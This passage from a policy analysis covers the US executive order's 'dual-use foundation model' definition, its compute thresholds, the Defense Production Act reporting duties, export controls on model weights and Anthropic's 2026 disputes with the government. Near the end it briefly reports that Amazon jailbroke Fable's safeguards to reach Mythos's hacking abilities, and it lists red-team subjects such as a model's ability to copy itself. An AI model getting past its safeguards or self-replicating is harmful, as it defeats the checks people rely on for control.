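A model with a trillion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens therefore reaches the threshold, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is just over 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third of the threshold.

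A ten-billion-parameter model, the smallest that NTIA thought could qualify, would need roughly 1,700 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. That is more than 100 times as many as Meta used. A great many models were thus large enough for section 3(k) but nowhere near large enough to report. (The rule also counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. Many recent models use a small fraction of theirs at a time, so a model with a trillion parameters may need much less compute than the example above.)

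The interim test covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations regardless of how dangerous they were, so it would miss a dangerous model below that threshold. According to Scharre, administration officials said they had picked the number to capture future systems but not existing ones. Leaked information put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold. The threshold therefore reflected how much compute the industry had used by 2023, just as the computer thresholds of the 1990s had followed the market, and nobody had shown that models became dangerous at that level.

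The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. A model with ten billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens of data such as DNA or protein sequences. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, approved of it as a way to catch narrow biological models, citing researchers who ran a drug-discovery program "in reverse". That appears to be the MegaSyn experiment, which even this lower threshold wouldn't have covered. Regardless of its compute, MegaSyn designed small molecules and didn't learn mainly from biological sequences.

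The lower threshold also fits badly with the definition. A model that handles only proteins isn't applicable "across a wide range of contexts", and NTIA reported in 2024 that biological design tools with more than ten billion parameters were only starting to appear. Strictly, such tools weren't dual-use foundation models, yet the interim rule covered "any model" above 10^23. NTIA thought that sufficiently capable biological tools of any size should be part of the discussion, which was sensible but meant setting the definition aside. Since the rule applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a company could include a good deal of biological data in a general model's training and face only the higher limit.

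The order's cluster limit applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. Fist estimated that this would take about 50,000 of the best chips of 2023. At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, which was typical for such work, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 40 days. A company could stay under the cluster limit by training on fewer chips for longer, but an American developer would still have had to report the model itself. A separate provision about foreign customers of American cloud companies was easier to avoid because it applied only if both the model and the cluster were over their limits.

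### Where later models stand

No publicly known model crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations while the order was in force. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, identifies Grok-3 as the first to cross it. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. The order also required companies to report planned training, so it could have applied to xAI before the revocation.

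Scharre's figures had implied almost exactly that date. He wrote that the compute used to train large models was doubling about every ten months. At that rate, it would reach five times GPT-4's level about 23 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Model | Estimated operations | Multiple of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.4 |
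| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 13 |

All but the last of these estimates come from Epoch AI, and some are uncertain because most companies don't publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". When it infers compute from a model's test scores, as it did for GPT-4.5, its estimates are typically off by a factor of about two. The figure for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, is even less reliable because it comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, which says only that the model "probably" used that much. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

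If the post is right, developers have also passed the next power of ten, 10^27 operations. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), on whether anyone will use that many before June 2027.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models (plausibly 10 to 80) would exceed 10^26 training operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Unless officials raised the threshold, which no developer had met in 2023, it would by then apply to much of the industry.

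The cluster limit has become outdated faster. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On Fist's conversion, that is 14 times the limit. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site at the time could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. At that pace, it would reach 10^26 operations in about a week.

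### What the agencies did with the term

NTIA's glossary treats "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model", even though it also states that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. This confusion affected the analysis. The NTIA report calls Mixtral 8x7B, a model by the French company Mistral, a dual-use foundation model, but it also concludes that no current model gave more help with CBRN weapons than sources already on the internet. Mixtral might have qualified because of some other danger, but NTIA didn't show that it did, and in practice applied the label based on size and generality.

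The order asked NTIA what to do about models whose weights anyone can download. After 332 written comments and two public events, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence couldn't show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for warning signs and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described the recommendations more warmly, as support for making powerful models widely available.

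NTIA based this on marginal risk, meaning the extra risk that publishing the weights would add. It counted a risk only if it passed three comparisons:

- It had to be greater than the risk from similar models whose weights were secret.
- It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the definition.
- It had to go beyond the risk from weights that were already public, since nobody can recall those.

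This test is hard to meet because, as NTIA acknowledged, researchers mostly study models after their release, so proof of danger might arrive too late to withhold the weights. NTIA proposed monitoring the leading closed models, because open ones were likely to have similar abilities within months or years. That would give some warning, provided the government could test the closed models properly.

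The order also assigned work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2025, NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute published a second draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The guidelines set seven objectives for developers: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell the public what they had done.

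Before training a model, a company following the draft would look at similar models already in use, predict what its own could do, and write "threat profiles" describing who might misuse it, how, and with what result. If its safety plan depended on keeping the weights secret, it should build the model only once it had dealt sufficiently with the risk of theft. Before release, experts would try to defeat the safeguards with about as much time and money as a real attacker. The company would then leave a "margin of safety" for tricks that attackers might discover later, and delay or limit the release if the remaining risk was too high. After release, it would publish regular reports and promise not to sue outside researchers who looked for flaws in good faith.

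The draft covers only deliberate misuse and expressly excludes accidents. It has appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, but none on models that escape human control, which was the order's third example. It also adds child sexual abuse images and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The institute's working version of "dual-use" therefore included harms that nobody in export control or biosecurity had used the word for.

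In 2024, some commenters on the first draft thought the category lumped too much together. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the institute presumed all dual-use models were alike. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. In the second draft, the institute conceded that its practices wouldn't suit every developer and that science might not yet allow some of the objectives, but it kept one set of objectives for all.

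NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, by which time the order had been revoked. The definition remained in at least one place, NIST's online glossary, which in May 2026 still had an entry for *dual-use foundation model* with the full text of section 3(k).

### The critics and their answers

The most thorough criticism of the definition is in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024), by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that includes Janet Napolitano, a former Secretary of Homeland Security. They argue that "foundation", "frontier", "dual-use" and "general purpose" have no stable meanings. In a footnote, they say that what the order calls "dual-use" is really "general purpose", a plainer term that they would prefer.

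They are right about the vocabulary, and NTIA's and the AI Safety Institute's use of the phrase supports them. But their own comparison of seven papers, bills and laws suggests that the confusion did limited harm, because the names vary much more than the compute thresholds. Four of the seven use 10^26 operations, and a fifth uses both 10^25 and 10^26. One of the four, a 2023 document by Alstott, the RAND scientist who helped with the order, applies the threshold to "frontier" models. The same threshold was therefore used under another name, which is more evidence that "dual-use" contributed little to the content of the category.

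Their larger complaint is that compute and size are poor measures of danger. They compare two models that detect objects in images, a task with civilian and military uses. The model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, while the one with 3 billion scored 73.4. They also report that, in less than a year, researchers raised the accuracy of image classifiers from 81.8 to 84.4 percent while cutting the operations needed by 42 percent.

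The first comparison shows that a small, specialised program can beat a large, general one at the task the small one was built for. That is a good argument against relying on section 3(k) alone, because a specialised program could be dangerous without meeting the definition. It is weaker evidence on whether compute can rank general models against each other. The second comparison is weaker than it looks because its figures, 17.6 and 10.2 billion operations, are far too small for training runs and measure the work of classifying a single image.

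Better evidence for their view came later. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 in the table above is right, GPT-5 also fell below 10^26, and the interim test would not have covered OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reviewers didn't judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

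Epoch AI still calls training compute a "useful proxy" for ability, because models trained with more compute tend to score better on tests. GPT-5 is also less of an exception than it seems, because the comparison counts only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once its experiments are included. The AI Safety Institute called compute and parameter counts useful in some cases but of "limited precision".

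The best defence of a compute threshold is that a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once it has something to test. Compute is a bad way to decide which models are dangerous but a reasonable way to decide who should report, and the order used it only for reporting. The order also told Commerce to keep the threshold up to date. Gupta and colleagues' comparison lists the 10^26 figure as part of the definition, but it belonged to the reporting rule.

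Critics also object that officials seldom ask what a dangerous person could already do without the model. Chemists, for instance, have designed drugs on computers since the 1980s. Section 3(k) answers this objection only slightly. "Substantially lowering the barrier" implies a comparison, but the text doesn't specify with what. NTIA and the AI Safety Institute both filled this gap by adopting marginal risk, so the government largely accepted the critics' view on this point.

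If officials assess marginal risk by comparing each new model only with the last, a series of small increases in risk can each look harmless and still add up to a large one. NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another, but it didn't explain how to measure the cumulative risk.

### Is AI dual-use in the older sense?

Armies and civilians both use AI, but it is harder to tell whether inventions pass between them. The patent analysis in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, by Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, is one of the few attempts to measure this. It covers 5,365 patents on AI, weapons and ammunition from European Union countries, dated from January 2008 to June 2018. Of these, 724 cited earlier patents, with 2,438 citations in all. If weapons designers were building on civilian AI, their patents should have cited AI patents, but none did, and no AI patent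 cited a weapons patent.

A company-by-company analysis of German patents showed hardly more. In one case a defence company, Airbus, cited the AI work of another, Lockheed Martin, and in three cases a civilian company cited a defence company.

This is evidence, though not strong, against the common assumption that AI moves easily from civilian firms into weapons. Governments can keep military patents secret, and companies often protect software as a trade secret or rent it from someone else. The sample also ends two years before GPT-3. Most importantly, an engineer can put AI into a weapon without citing a patent on it. The same study did find both civilian and military AI projects in 13 documents from a German research institute that works for both kinds of client.

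Schmid and colleagues see value in sorting uses into beneficial and malicious, but they also want to keep the distinction between civilian and military uses because it draws attention to AI used to watch people or select targets. Section 3(k) doesn't draw that distinction. An army's use of a language model to choose targets wouldn't bring the model closer to meeting the definition unless the model also posed a serious risk to the United States. The order left military uses of AI to a separate national security memorandum.

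## Did the word bring Defense Production Act powers?

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI companies report to the government. The provisions it relied on don't contain the word "dual-use". They depend on "national defense", a term so broad that in May 2022 President Biden could use the act to speed up the production of infant formula.

### What the act allows

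Congress passed the *Defense Production Act of 1950* early in the Korean War so that the armed forces could get what they needed from private industry. Its original powers to seize property and control wages, prices and consumer credit ended in 1952 and 1953.

The strongest surviving power, in section 101, lets the President require a company to accept a contract that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform it before its other work. The company must be capable of doing the job but doesn't have to be a defense contractor. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities, although he must make further findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and other incentives to expand production.

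Section 705 lets the President gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as far as administering the act requires. The President can require reports and record-keeping from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. This power expressly covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. A court can order a company to comply with a subpoena and punish it for contempt if it refuses. Anyone who wilfully disobeys the section risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government can't publish its answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defense.

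BIS, which also runs export controls, carries out these studies, and they are usually routine. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organisations on what was holding back 3D printing in defense manufacturing, according to a government release on Newsroom America.

The act's definition of "national defense" includes programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would badly damage national security, including "national economic security and national public health or safety". Congress has widened the definition of national defense over the years, and with it the purposes for which presidents can use the act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating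 the Defense Production Act* points out.

Presidents of both parties have taken advantage of this. The Biden administration used the act to support clean energy. In October 2026 the Trump administration put $42 million of DPA money into a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". That is a reasonable criticism of the policy, but Congress wrote much of the expansion into the act itself.

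### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) covered companies developing a potential dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one. Under the text in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring information from them "on an ongoing basis".

Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to state who owned and held the model weights and how they guarded them. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful, and explain what they had done to meet safety objectives.

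The order required NIST to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects: help for non-state actors with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. This interim duty covered only tests a company had chosen to run, so a company that hadn't tested for a danger had nothing to report about it.

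Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above the order's interim limit had to report its location and total computing power, even if they had no plans to train a model.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in late January 2024 that her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies. The companies would have to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model, and share their safety data. On 29 January the White House announced that it had used the act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information, especially safety test results.

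These statements showed that Commerce had demanded reports, but not how many companies had answered or what the answers contained. Since no publicly known model had reached the 10^26 threshold, the early reports may have mostly covered plans, security and computing clusters. Officials would still have learned something they couldn't easily learn elsewhere, but less than the announcement suggested.

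### The September 2024 proposal

BIS ran a pilot survey in 2024 and that September proposed a rule to require regular reporting. The rule would have added AI to the existing regulations on industrial-base surveys, whose legal basis is section 705.

| | October 2023 order | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, with no fixed schedule | Every quarter |
| Future plans | Any planned training | Activities planned for the next six months |
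| General models | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 training operations | No separate threshold |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations a second, with connections above 100 gigabits a second | The same computing speed, with connections above 300 gigabits a second |

A company over a threshold would first notify BIS, which would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order. The company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. If it stopped the work, it would have to confirm this for the next seven quarters. The rule covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, along with anyone in the United States. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

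Dropping the biological threshold removed the only part of the interim test that could have covered a small, specialised model. Raising the connection-speed threshold mattered less because the leading AI clusters of 2024 commonly used links faster than the new threshold.

The DPA set the penalties, including a $10,000 fine. That fine is trivial to a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model, so the threat of prison for an individual or a court order against the company would have mattered more.

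BIS took comments on its proposed rule until 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule was therefore not binding, and the revocation removed the instruction behind it. The revocation did not change section 705, so another administration could send AI companies a similar survey without reviving the order or its vocabulary.

### Can a survey power support this?

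The government's legal argument begins with the broad meaning of "national defense", which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could threaten both. The armed forces and their suppliers also use AI. When BIS proposed the rule, it cited military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software as examples. If the companies that build the leading models are part of the industry that supports national defense, section 705 lets the government study them and require reports for that purpose.

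Whether AI developers belonged to the "domestic industrial base" was more debatable in 2023 than it is now. The act's definition includes companies that already supply defense needs and those that the government could reasonably expect to do so. When Biden signed the order, OpenAI's published rules still banned military uses of its models. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all had Pentagon contracts.

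It is harder to say whether safety tests provide information about industrial capacity. The act is mainly about supply, so section 4.2 gave its purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That purpose fits questions about the security of a model's weights, because the armed forces may lose a product they depend on if a foreign spy steals or sabotages the weights. It fits less well with a test of whether a chatbot can help a terrorist grow a pathogen, because the result doesn't affect whether the Army can buy the chatbot. To justify that test, the government would have to rely on the act's policy statement, which calls for using the act's powers to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks.

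Opponents of the reporting duty replied that a power to conduct surveys does not extend to supervising an industry. In a survey, the government normally questions a group of companies about a problem and then produces a study. Section 4.2 required companies to keep reporting on products they had not yet built. The government had also announced no plan to place priority orders for AI or to subsidise its production. On this view, the information was for regulating AI and had little to do with administering the act.

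The text of the act supports the government's position. Section 705 mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping, none of which suggests a single questionnaire, and it allows industry studies whether or not a purchase follows. Commerce had also already used the act to question a commercial industry about security in 2011, when it made telecommunications companies disclose foreign-made equipment in their networks out of concern about Chinese spying. Quarterly reports are more demanding than that survey was, but AI models change faster than telephone networks, which is a reason to collect information more often.

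Section 705 doesn't let officials act on what they learn by delaying a training run, requiring a safeguard or blocking a release. The order didn't claim such a power either, and any later licensing system that relied on the reports would have needed another legal basis.

Some critics made the broader objection that Congress had not clearly authorised the use of section 705 to oversee advanced AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political significance, a principle known as the major questions doctrine. Congress had passed no law on the oversight of advanced AI, and the members who wrote section 705 in 1950 were thinking about factories. In June 2024 the court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which removed an advantage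 BIS might have had.

Defenders could reply that collecting reports from at most 15 companies is a modest step compared with reorganising the electricity industry, the issue in the 2022 case, and that courts usually give presidents more room on national security. The second argument has been somewhat weaker since February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law didn't authorise Trump's tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. But a court that took the doctrine seriously could still uphold the AI survey, because section 705 mentions reports, whereas the 1977 law doesn't mention tariffs.

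The free speech objection is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts generally accept laws that make businesses disclose plain facts, such as the contents of a product, but are more suspicious of laws that make them give opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided a few days before BIS announced its proposal, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

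The AI reports would have included facts, such as the size of a cluster and the location of model weights. They would also have covered whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which is partly a matter of judgement and something companies disagree about. But the California reports were for publication, while section 705 protects answers that a company submits in confidence. The government could probably have defended most of its questions by keeping them factual, and dropped the rest without losing much.

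No court ruled on any of this before the order was revoked. The leading companies had little reason to sue, since they had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks. The government had the stronger argument on collecting information, though its case for asking about bioweapons was weaker than its case for asking about theft and reliability.

### What the label added

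A judge deciding the case would have looked for a connection to national defense. The label "dual-use" could not have created one, because a president can't expand a statute's scope by naming something. The term's older meaning didn't help much either. A product with civilian and military uses is a good candidate for an industrial-base study, but the order's definition didn't require any military use.

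The list of serious risks in section 3(k) nearly matches the one in the DPA's definition of critical infrastructure. Since protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defense, that wording could have helped a government lawyer connect the order to the act. The connection is imperfect because the DPA describes systems whose loss would be disastrous, while the order describes models whose use might be. Any help from that wording would have been the same if the order had not called the models "dual-use."

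The order's drafters didn't need the word "dual-use" to write a reporting duty for similar models under another national-security law. Section 4.2(c) told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The section took its authority from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

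Officials didn't rely on the word "dual-use" in public either. In the fact sheet issued with the order, the White House described the DPA duty as applying to any foundation model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. BIS kept "dual-use foundation model" in the text of its proposal but used "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models" in the title, and the duty to notify BIS depended on the amount of compute.

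One part of the DPA does attach consequences to dual-use goods. Its rules on foreign investment let a government committee review deals involving American companies, with stricter treatment for some companies that make "critical technologies". These technologies include many of the items on the Commerce Control List. But those items count as critical because BIS has listed them, and the 2023 order put no AI model on the list. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the committee works separately from the rest of the DPA.

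So the word was not legally necessary, but it could still have helped justify using the DPA. "Dual-use" associates a commercial product with weapons, which makes a Korean War statute seem a less surprising way to question software companies. It may also have made BIS look like the natural office for the job, although BIS already ran the industry surveys. No drafter has said publicly that the team chose the term for either reason, and the DPA's use for infant formula suggests that the White House didn't need much help justifying its use of the law.

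### The act since 2025

Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress missed the deadline in 2025, and most of the powers lapsed on 30 September (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse*). In November Congress extended the act to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and in December the annual defense bill extended it again, to 30 September 2026.

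The latest extension is even shorter. Trump signed a stopgap spending act on 2 September 2026, and the Senate text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's expiry to 11 December 2026. The act passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

The power to demand information, in Section 705, lasts as long as the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If Congress misses the December deadline, the President will lose most of his power to issue priority orders, but BIS can still demand information for two more years.

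A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the President use priority orders only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit might be weaker than it seems, since dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time and some have lasted for decades. The bill would also widen the definition of "national defense" to emphasise public health. It had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August.

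### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2023 order used the mildest of the DPA's powers. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use a much stronger one against Anthropic.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the disagreement that followed. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

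On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of the week to agree. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either invoke the DPA to make Anthropic provide Claude on the military's terms or designate the company a supply-chain risk. That designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in illegal surveillance and that a contractor shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic said current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and could enable mass surveillance on a scale that existing law didn't anticipate. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

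The threats were less contradictory than Amodei suggested, because a customer that depends on a product has more reason to worry about a supplier who might restrict it. But the threats did imply opposite remedies, since the DPA would have kept Claude in military systems and the designation would remove it.

Whether the DPA threat would have worked is uncertain. Section 101 lets the government make a company accept an order and fill it before others. But Commerce's rules generally let a supplier refuse such an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply what was ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were part of its regular terms and that it didn't sell a version of Claude without them. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model and that the President's power to require performance overrides a seller's policy on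 use. Commerce can also direct a supplier to accept some orders that it could otherwise refuse. The Pentagon would have had a stronger case for lifting a contract restriction than for making Anthropic retrain the model, which looks more like ordering a new product.

Amodei didn't give way, and the Pentagon chose the designation instead of the DPA. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws.

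In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the two laws. The judge found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

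Neither ruling settled what the Pentagon could have done under the DPA. Section 101 requires only that the President consider a contract necessary or appropriate for national defense, so the threat didn't depend on classing Claude as dual-use. It also didn't depend on the 2023 order, which Trump had revoked more than a year earlier.

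## What happened when export-control law was applied to AI models?

In the last week of Biden's presidency, BIS added AI model weights to the Commerce Control List. It did so through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, published on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule dealt with chips, including caps on how many some countries could buy. Weights were listed under a new entry, 4E091, in which the E denotes technology, so BIS was treating them as a kind of know-how.

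The official summary in the Federal Register refers to the weights of "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. The term "dual-use" again didn't affect which models were covered, since a company only had to check how much compute it had used and whether it had published the weights. The order required companies whose models crossed the threshold to report to the government, but the rule would have gone further by requiring them to get a licence, or qualify for an exception, before sending the weights abroad.

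The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies produced with American technology. It warned American cloud companies that a foreign firm might get around the control by having its American subsidiary train an advanced model on the cloud companies' machines and then take the weights out of the country.

Models with published weights were exempt. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain weights once they are public.

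The Trump administration never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce issued a press release calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announcing its rescission. But a press release can't repeal a regulation, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditors, notes that one version of the release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission and another said it had "initiated" one. GAO concluded that even Commerce's promise not to enforce the rule itself counted as a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

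The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House budget office a follow-up rule in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026 in a rule on a different subject, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed entry 4E091.

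In June 2026 the entry was still in the regulations, but Commerce was not enforcing it. If the rough estimate for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is right, training that model took 13 times the entry's compute threshold. But Commerce relied on other provisions when it acted against Mythos. Invoking an entry it had told the industry to ignore would have been awkward, and the entry covered model weights, which Anthropic wasn't sending to its customers.

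### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, warned that it was unusually good at hacking, and held it back from wide release. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos but more safeguards (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and the supplier of much of its computing, had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models.

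Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, with no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia got in 2022, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Anthropic would need an individual licence until further notice to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, but not permanent residents.

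Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, though Lutnick hadn't told it to cut off Americans. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models kept running.

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios describes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove says the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Export controls still applied to Fable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

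On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said Commerce could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

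### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's fullest public explanation on X. He said a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had broken through the guardrails separating Fable, the consumer product, from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, it "reluctantly" used export controls, which it wanted to lift once Anthropic had repaired the flaw, Tom's Hardware reports. Sacks also denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

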